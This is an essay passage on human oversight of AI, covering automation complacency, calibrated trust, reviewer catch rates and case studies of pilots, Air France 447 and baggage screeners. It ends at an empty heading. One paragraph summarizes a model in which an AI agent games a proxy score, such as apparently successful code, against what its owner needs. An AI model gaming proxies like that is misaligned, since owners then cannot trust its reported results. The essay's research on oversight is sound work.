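# Calibrated Trust Versus User Comfort in Human Oversight of AI

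## What calibrated trust means and why comfort could work against it

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches, approves or corrects the work of an AI system. For example, a lawyer might review a contract that a language model drafted, or a clerk might approve payments that software has matched to invoices. Companies and governments treat this oversight as a safeguard because they assume the person will notice when the system is wrong.

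Researchers have doubted that assumption for more than forty years. People tend to check a system less when it usually works, a habit called automation complacency. They also lose the ability to do or judge a task unaided when they stop practising it, which is called skill decay. As a remedy, most of this literature recommends calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand.

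Customers like comfort, meaning a product that feels easy, pleasant and uninterrupted. Checking a machine's work takes effort, so the companies that sell these systems might also have a reason to design their products to avoid it. Nine cases bear on whether that happens: airline pilots, airport baggage screeners, drivers with assistance systems, doctors who use AI in colonoscopy and breast screening, experiments that make people think before they see the AI's answer, raters and analysts who check AI work with AI help, programmers who approve a coding agent's commands, chat assistants trained on what users like, and the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight.

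### The supervisor's job

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person watches, approves or takes over. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defined it as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes" in systems that otherwise run automatically. Their examples were power plants, modern aircraft and military command centres. They saw it as a third stage in their field. Engineers had first fitted dials and levers to human eyes and hands, then learned to analyse person and machine as a single control loop. In the third stage, a computer closed the loop and the person directed it from outside. The report's contributors called themselves "neophytes" at designing for this stage, and noted that industry and government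 were adopting the technology whether or not the art of design was ready.

A text on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society website divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Someone who reviews AI output often does only the monitoring, diagnosing and intervening. Other people have already chosen the task and set up the system. The reviewer checks the output, decides whether something is wrong, and accepts, changes or rejects it. The reviewer can learn from experience only if someone reports how the case turned out, which doesn't happen in many jobs.

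### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why overseeing an automated system is harder than it looks. It deals mainly with process industries, where operators sat in control rooms and stepped in when the automatic controls failed.

The argument starts with the designer, who may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These are mostly watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

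Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. After months of only watching, an experienced operator starts to perform more like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state, which takes time to learn, and someone suddenly called in by an alarm has not had that time. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

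The timing makes this worse, because operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. That requires more skill than average, and automation has left them with less practice.

Bainbridge thought these problems remain even when the operator only monitors the system and can call for help. Citing research on vigilance, Bainbridge states that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitor's job an "impossible task" for a more basic reason. The company installed the computer because it makes the decisions better than the operator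 does. The operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make those decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator should use to accept or reject them.

The early automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and the next generation of operators would not have those skills. The systems that work best may require the most spending on operator training because they so rarely need human help.

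Some of this doesn't carry over to AI. Losing fine manual control matters in a plant that can go out of control in seconds, but a lawyer with a draft contract can take the afternoon. Some work is also much easier to check than to do. For example, it can take days to write a program and a minute to see that it crashes. The point about knowledge carries over better. The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) restates it for AI with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing machine-drafted contracts and at some point can no longer sense when a necessary clause is missing. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the point about generations. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work also stops producing the people who could later check it. These arguments describe a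 mechanism, but they don't establish how fast reviewers lose skill or in which jobs.

Bainbridge proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator. She also recommended that when a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. She considered artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system.

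### Calibrated trust, and what people do with it

Bainbridge's operator may be unable to check, but whether a person even tries to check depends partly on trust. Most later work takes its vocabulary from the review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine.

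They used "calibration" to mean the match between that attitude and what the system can really do. They drew it as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust equals capability on the diagonal and exceeds it above the line, which is overtrust. Below the line, the person trusts the system less than its capability warrants, which they called distrust and other writers call undertrust.

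A single level of trust can match a system's average capability and still be useless, so Lee and See added two more properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to a particular moment and set of conditions. Suppose software reads printed invoices correctly 99% of the time and handwritten ones 70% of the time. A clerk who trusts it "about 90%" on everything may be right on average but still check the printed invoices too much and the handwritten ones too little.

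Parasuraman and Riley had already named the behaviours that go with bad calibration in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation. It includes failures of monitoring caused by complacency, and also automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Disuse is the neglect of a system that would have helped. Their third term, abuse, is close to the starting point of Bainbridge's argument. It applies when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the machine.

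Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. In paper mills, their example of disuse, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the controllers' benefit.

Because both errors do harm, Lee and See's first recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They also suggested that, in some circumstances, a simpler and less capable system might serve better than a stronger one whose workings the user cannot follow. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that display explanations, also argues for appropriate rather than greater trust. It criticizes researchers for frequently measuring trust as one overall rating, which cannot show whether the trust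 was warranted because it isn't linked to how well the system performed on the cases the user saw.

The trust people report can also differ from how they act. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with the output, whether they accept, change or reject it. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, because workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort involved also affect what people do. A clerk who thinks little of the software may still approve everything it produces at the end of a Friday, while one who admires it may check every line because the firm's rules require it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines overreliance by people's actions rather than their feelings. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions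 of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review of AI advice in risky settings, concludes that reliance does not consistently fall when reported trust does. The evidence is thin, since the review covers six studies and only one deliberately exposed users to AI errors, but it is enough to make one wary of treating a customer survey as evidence that people are checking the output.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibration presupposes that somebody knows the correct answer, that the standard for judging it doesn't change, and that the decision itself is fixed. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the left path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury.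 The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but that didn't show whether distance was the right thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol would therefore use calibration only for well-defined problems. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, since calibration is a good standard for reading invoices but a doubtful one for deciding whether to change careers.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

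When a task has a correct answer, a reviewer's work can be measured with two rates. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Overreliance lowers the catch rate, and underreliance raises the false rejection rate.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that some research skips both and measures how accurate the person and the system are together, then compares that with the person's accuracy alone. But when the system is good, the joint figure barely reflects the reviewer's contribution.

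If an AI gets 950 of 1,000 items right, a reviewer who approves everything ends with 95.0% accuracy. A second reviewer catches 40% of the 50 errors (20) and wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 correct items (19). If every catch becomes a correct item and every false rejection becomes an error, the final count is 950 + 20 − 19 = 951, or 95.1%. The results differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, even though the second reviewer stopped 20 errors that the first let through.

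The table adds two more reviewers of the same 1,000 items.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Errors stopped | Correct items spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 40% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 95.1% |
| Spots one error, approves the rest | 2% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 95.1% |
| Checks with great suspicion | 80% | 6% | 40 | 57 | 93.3% |

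An employer who judged reviewers only by accuracy would rate the one who stopped 20 errors the same as the one who stopped a single error, and would dismiss the one who stopped 40.

If *a* is the system's accuracy, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the reviewer's false rejection rate, final accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. The reviewer therefore improves on the system only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For a system that is 95% accurate, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong item as a right one. At 99% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 99. A reviewer with a 2% false rejection rate would then reject about 20 correct items per thousand, with only 10 errors to catch, and so would lower final accuracy even if the same performance had improved on a less accurate system.

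Mistakes rarely all cost the same, so which errors a reviewer catches can matter more than how many. That result alone is therefore not a reason to remove the reviewer. Suppose a missed error sends $1,000 to the wrong account and a false rejection takes $20 worth of somebody's time for a second look. The 20 catches in the example then save $20,000, and the 19 false rejections cost $380.

High agreement with a good system is similarly misleading. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, point out that people who follow every recommendation of an accurate system will score well just by complying. Their scores don't show whether they can tell good advice from bad. To find out, evaluators have to look separately at the cases where the system was wrong.

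Some researchers also record the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines correct self-reliance as cases where the person's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the person kept the first answer. Correct AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first, received right advice and switched. These measures are closely related to the catch rate and its counterpart for correct output, and they show more about how the advice affected the person. But they need a first answer from the person before the AI's answer appears, and most reviewing jobs don't provide one. The catch rate doesn't need a first answer, but without one it can't distinguish a reviewer who dropped a right answer because of the AI's advice from one who never had the right answer.

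Catch rates are also hard to measure because someone has to know which outputs were wrong, and a good system makes few errors. A catch rate of 40% measured on 50 errors is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 54%. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, collecting 50 errors takes 50,000 outputs, each reliably checked. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that more capable systems make more convincing mistakes, so as systems improve, the remaining errors may be harder to see as well as rarer.

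### The incentive argument

A reviewer's catch rate can fall a long way before anyone notices, but the effort of checking is obvious every day. Designers use the word "friction" for any effort or interruption a product imposes on its user, on purpose or not, such as a confirmation box, a warning, or a second screen to read.

Comfort could work against oversight because users notice the burden of a check more than its benefit. They feel the friction every day, but when the check catches an error, nothing bad happens, so the benefit is hard to appreciate. When an error slips through, part of the loss often falls on someone else, such as a client or a member of the public. Users therefore prefer a product without the check, and a seller who follows their preferences removes it.

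In a hypothetical case, a check takes a user twenty minutes a day, worth $17 at $51 an hour. It prevents $40 a day in expected losses, of which the user would bear $10 and other people $30. The check is worth having overall, since it saves $40 for $17. But the user gives up $17 of time to save $10, so even a careful, well-informed user is $7 a day worse off with the check and prefers the product without it.

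The user would keep the check if they bore more than 17/40, or 42.5%, of the loss. Because caught errors are so hard to see, a user who bears all $40 might believe the check saves only $15 and drop it by mistake. Better information would correct that mistake but would do nothing about losses that fall on strangers.

Comfort might also affect trust directly. Lee and See found that people's trust in websites and other interfaces often follows surface features, such as layout, colours and photographs, that have no obvious link to what the system can do. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a smooth interface can foster overreliance by signalling that oversight is unnecessary. If they are right, a seller who removes a prompt takes away a chance to check the system and also makes users less inclined to check it.

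Put like this, the argument is plausible and a little too easy, since one can tell the story about any product. For evidence to count against it, it has to commit itself to four claims:

1. Users dislike the check enough to complain, switch it off or change products.
2. They bear, or notice, too little of the loss that it prevents.
3. Sellers respond by weakening the check, when nothing else obliges them to keep it.
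4. The weaker check lowers the catch rate for errors that matter.

Each can turn out false. Sellers might keep an unpopular check for years, or customers might pay extra for one. A company might drop half its warnings, and its users might still catch as many errors as before. Removing a check can also be good design, as it would be if the one in the example prevented only $12 a day in losses. The removal of a prompt therefore proves little by itself.

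Catalini and colleagues formalize the argument. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls steadily with computing power, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. At some point it becomes rational for a firm to deploy unverified output, because the firm keeps the gains and spreads the risk over everyone else. This result depends on the model's assumptions. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues more bluntly that buyers and investors reward speed and engagement but offer no corresponding return for trustworthiness. The paper argues for independent certification and relies on the history of social media, which is suggestive but concerns products that sold attention.

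The incentive can also fail inside the organisation that uses the system, even without a seller's influence. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) names medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as areas where caseloads and time pressure make it hard for reviewers to think independently, while performance pay may not reflect the value of doing so. A reviewer whose manager counts finished cases has the same problem as the user in the example, because most of the benefit of their effort goes to others.

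However, errors also drive customers away, and a business that has paid out on a machine's mistake may look for a product with better checks. Catalini and colleagues similarly expect that as machine output becomes cheap, firms will compete on their ability to verify it and insure the result.

Liability rules can also shift the loss. In the example, putting another $7 a day of the loss on the user would make the check break even for the user. Putting the $30 on the seller would do more, because the seller would then gain $30 a day from a check that leaves the user $7 worse off, and could afford a discount that more than makes up for the annoyance.

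Economic theory also gives no single answer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that puts some weight on a proxy score, such as apparently successful code, at the expense of what the firm needs. The owner can buy verification, such as hidden tests, and each unit shrinks that weight by the same proportion, so one unit leaves about 37% of it and two leave about 14%. In the model, owners buy slightly too much verification when firms have no risk in common, and a small coordinated cut would make society better off. When firms share a risk, verification also makes losses less likely, so the case for cutting it no longer follows. Even without that effect, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare. Whether the market undersupplies verification therefore depends on whether firms' failures are connected and on what they would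 otherwise buy with the money.

The last objection is to the fourth claim, that less friction means fewer catches. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse the operator rather than help. According to Parasuraman and Riley, excessive warnings are so common partly because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed problems without considering how rare the problem is. If a system is 99% accurate and its warning fires on 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, then in 1,000 outputs the warning will fire correctly 9 times and falsely about 50 times. A user who learns to click past it is responding sensibly to a signal that is wrong about five times out of six, but will also click past the nine correct warnings. Removing most of the warnings would make the product more comfortable and could raise the catch rate, provided that those left are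 the ones worth reading.

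## Airline pilots: monitoring a reliable autopilot and keeping flying skills

An airliner's autopilot holds course, altitude and speed for most of a flight, and a flight management computer directs its turns. The pilots program these systems, watch them, and take over when something goes wrong. To do that, they have to notice a false reading or a wrong turn and be able to fly without the automation. Researchers have tested error detection mostly on students and other volunteers at desktop simulators, and manual flying on working airline pilots.

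### Watching gauges that usually fix themselves

NASA's incident reporting system used the term "complacency" for crews that had wrongly assumed all was well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation causes complacency, using a simulator in which people did several tasks at once. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

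Twenty-four adults each did three cockpit tasks on a monitor. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third task, watching four gauges for readings that drifted out of range, was mostly automated. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

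Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half of the constant-reliability group, the computer detected 14 of them in every block, and for the other half it detected 9. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The two groups therefore had the same average reliability and differed only in how consistent it was.

In the first block, the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they detected. From the second block on, the variable group detected more. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to imitate a complete failure. The constant group's detection rate then improved but remained below the variable group's.

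This experiment only partly supports the usual explanation of complacency, that users relax because the system is good. Within the constant group, people whose computer missed 7 of 16 faults did not watch it significantly better than people whose computer missed 2. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people settle early on a view of how a device behaves and then stop revising it, which is easier when the device always behaves the same way. But with 24 participants in all, the subgroups were too small to rule out a real effect of reliability. The instructions may also have mattered, since the researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel while supervising the gauges.

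Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So people monitored poorly only when they had other tasks to do, as most people who supervise a machine at work do.

Making automation erratic to keep people alert isn't an attractive remedy, and Bainbridge had already rejected a similar idea. With Navy funding, Parasuraman and colleagues were studying another option, adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and computer. In a separate experiment, participants alternated between ten-minute blocks of manual and partly automated work. Automating one task often improved their performance on the others, and they returned to manual control without lasting loss. But skills hardly fade in ten minutes, so this is weak evidence about pilots who have let automation fly for years.

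### Missed events and wrong advice

A person can also err by following a machine's bad advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full results.

Eighty undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and recommended the wrong response to another six. The researchers told these participants that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error with a glance at them.

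Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), and nearly a quarter followed it all six times. Overall, participants with the aid caught an average of 5.64 of its 12 errors (47%).

The aid still helped its users overall. They responded correctly to 88.7% of all events, compared with 83.7% for the unaided group. They got about 11 more right than that group on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly (83.0, against 71.9), and about 6 fewer right on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping if it had been wrong on roughly one event in five, assuming people kept relying on it just as much.

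Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) drew a warning from this experiment about automation's "seductively comforting displays", but the participants' own ratings don't support it. Both groups found the tasks equally difficult and reported equal effort, so the aid had not made the work feel easier. Its users also underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. By the survey measure they undertrusted the aid, yet they followed most of its wrong advice. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for following wrong advice.

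Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some were firmly told to verify the aid's advice or saw the word "Verify" next to each recommendation, and others had a lesson about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. None of these remedies reduced missed events. Only the lesson reduced how often students wrongly followed advice, from 3.84 times in six under ordinary training to 2.59. The second members of the pairs also had multiplication problems to solve, so they are reasonable stand-ins for busy copilots but not for dedicated checkers. The failure of the "Verify" label is more discouraging, since designers can easily add such a reminder to any product.

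In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute both kinds of error mainly to attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. As a result, they miss problems that the machine misses and don't check its wrong advice against the evidence. Even people who check may look at the right gauge without taking in the reading, or discount a reading that contradicts the machine.

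On this account, there is no particular reason for experts to be immune. Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in individuals or teams, though training does seem able to reduce it. Skitka's lesson reduced the wrong advice students followed by about a third, but those who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong advice.

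### Which flying skills fade

A pilot who notices a failure in time still has to fly the aircraft. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were. Airline pilots today fly regularly, so the worry is that they will lose the skills they don't use because a computer does those tasks for them.

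In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a full flight simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with flight management computers. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, then took away the navigation computer, and finally introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that announces them. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine requests but never pointed out a problem.

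| Type of skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-eye | Holding course on arrival, flying by hand from basic instruments | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Hand-eye | Staying within 10 knots of the assigned speed, same conditions | 7 of 48 assignments (4 of 48 on autopilot) |
| Cognitive | Setting the final approach course without the navigation computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Cognitive | Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
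| Cognitive | Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Cognitive | Holding altitude with one faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Cognitive | Avoiding a stall warning when all airspeed readings were false | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' hand-eye skills had mostly held up, although they had some trouble controlling speed during the busy climb after an abandoned approach. Their cognitive skills had declined more. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a navigation error. With the faulty altimeter, all 16 said aloud that something was wrong, but five did not cross-check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Scoring pilots only on whether they detected the fault would have counted these five as successes.

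The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills by following along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they stop following along. This is plausible, but pilots who are weaker at navigation might also find it harder to follow along.

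The sample is too small for precise rates, since six pilots out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 65%. The pilots also had not been tested earlier, whereas the colonoscopy research compared doctors' unaided detection before and after AI arrived. The evidence that the pilots' skills had declined comes from their own reports that they had once learned them well and from the older experiments on forgetting. I would put more weight on the contrast between the two types of skill, because it matches what Mengelkoch's group found with a different method.

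That contrast matters for office work because nearly everyone who reviews a machine's output needs to keep track of a case and work out what an odd result means, while few need manual skills like a pilot's.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes from the flight recorders.

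The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds".

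The crew noticed the failure almost at once, but neither copilot connected it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The flying copilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb and lose speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, but by the time it was correct again the aircraft had lost about 50 knots.

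At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, indicating that the wings were close to losing their lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the copilot at the controls kept raising it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had peaked at 38,000 feet and was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The measured speeds then became invalid, and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted, so the correct action set off an alarm. The crew never diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

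The flying copilot had 2,936 flying hours, the other copilot 6,547 and the captain 10,988, but long-haul flying gives little practice per hour. In the previous six months the flying copilot had logged 368 hours and 16 landings, or one landing for every 23 hours in the air. Crew records published by BEA show that both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, the flying copilot four months before the accident. These records contradict AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, which stated that neither copilot had trained to fly with doubtful airspeed readings. The AVweb report also stated that neither had trained to hand-fly the jet at high altitude.

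The accident shows that a qualified crew can notice a fault within seconds, have recently practised for it, and still lose an aircraft that could have gone on flying. It cannot show how often handovers fail. Other A330 and A340 crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and any estimate of the failure rate would have to include the flights that landed safely. Nor can it show that automation had eroded the copilots' skill, because nobody knows how they would have flown with more practice, or whether they had ever mastered hand-flying at that altitude. In simulator tests by Casner and colleagues, almost all the pilots also followed false airspeed readings as far as a stall warning, and half of them triggered it four times or more before they resolved the problem. These results make it hard to blame the accident on two unusually poor pilots.

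### Who pays for practice

Regulators already required airlines to keep testing their pilots. The Air France captain's record lists a simulator training session and a simulator check on consecutive days in October 2008, and another pair in April 2009. It also lists checks on normal flights. Pilots must also fly often enough to stay qualified. The other copilot had flown the outward leg to Rio himself because he needed recent experience to keep his rating.

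After the accident, BEA issued 41 safety recommendations, which *Flying* magazine reported included better initial and recurrent training, improved simulators and more realistic exercises. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Since 2019, its rules have also required simulator practice in recovering from full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

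More simulator sessions will help only if they include the right exercises. Seven of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues tested said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they handled the faults in the test no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those failures rather than diagnose new ones.

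Airlines pay for all this and pass at least some of the cost on in fares. The cost per passenger is small because each pilot carries so many people. Suppose that recurrent training costs $20,000 per pilot per year, including pay for days not spent flying. The pilots in the 747 experiment had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year. With two pilots and 300 passengers, the training would cost each passenger about 21 cents per hour, or $2.14 on a ten-hour flight. A company that trained a clerk to check $30 invoices would have to spread the expense over far less value.

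Competition doesn't push airlines to drop the checks either, because the rules also bind their rivals. If the checks were voluntary, an airline could skip them and save money for years before anything went wrong, and passengers buying tickets couldn't tell. Pilots have their own reason to accept the inconvenience, since they are on board and could die if they miss an error. In the incentive argument, by contrast, users abandon a check because most of the loss falls on strangers.

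Criminal penalties probably add little to these motives. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 per death, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the accident. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reported that the appeals court named inadequate pilot training among the known risks the companies should have dealt with sooner. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* called the penalties symbolic but predicted significant damage to the companies' reputations. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026), so the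 question of blame remains open 17 years after the crash.

When practice is optional, pilots do the easier kind. Many airlines let them switch off automation in flight to keep their skills sharp, which costs almost nothing. Of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment, 11 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The flight director shows which control movements to make, so the pilot has much less to work out. Only two sometimes turned that off as well, and none of the 16 practised navigating without the computer's route. Pilots may have good reasons to leave the flight director on, since a busy approach with passengers aboard is a poor place to practise. But Casner and colleagues judged that following it by hand probably isn't enough to keep instrument skills sharp.

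## Airport baggage screeners: finding rare threats and being tested with planted ones

Airport baggage screeners look at each X-ray image for a few seconds and decide whether the bag contains a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. Real bombs and guns hardly ever turn up. Many airports test screeners during ordinary work by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real luggage, whereas airlines test pilots in simulators.

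Baggage screeners have much the same task as people who review the output of a very accurate AI system. Both look for a rare bad item in a long run of good ones. Screening isn't strictly supervisory control, though, because screeners inspect passengers' bags rather than a machine's decisions.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search images somewhat like those screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect.

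Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people miss rare targets because they answer too quickly. After answering "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row, people speed up and may press the key before they have taken in what they saw. The researchers had 20 young adults look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of tools when half the displays had one and 31% when 2% did. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Before their corrections, the people with the key had missed 27% of the rare tools, so they had noticed many of them just after answering. Fleck and Mitroff therefore wanted screeners to be able to rewind the conveyor belt.

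Haste doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. When a later experiment put targets in 98% of simulated bags, false alarms rose, according to the abstract quoted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010). But people did not rush their very frequent "yes" answers, as they would have if repetition simply made them careless. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that people could tell targets from other objects equally well at every prevalence. Prevalence changed how suspicious an object had to look before they reported it and how long they searched before giving up.

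When threats are rare, a screener can make fewer mistakes overall by raising the threshold for suspicion. Suppose a screener gives each bag a suspicion score, the scores of harmless and dangerous bags follow bell curves of equal width, and dangerous bags average three standard deviations higher. If half the bags are dangerous, the threshold that minimises mistakes is midway between the two averages, and the screener misses 7% of threats. If 1% are dangerous, that threshold rises to about the average score of dangerous bags, and the screener misses 51%. In 10,000 bags with 100 threats, the higher threshold adds about 45 misses and removes about 650 false alarms. It is therefore better only if missing a threat is less harmful than about 15 unnecessary searches, and missing a bomb is clearly more harmful than that.

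Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Casner and colleagues had found that airline pilots whose minds wandered made more navigation errors. These explanations may all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. For example, an undo key helps someone who answered too fast, but not someone who looked at a gun and mistook it for a hairdryer.

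### Trained searchers

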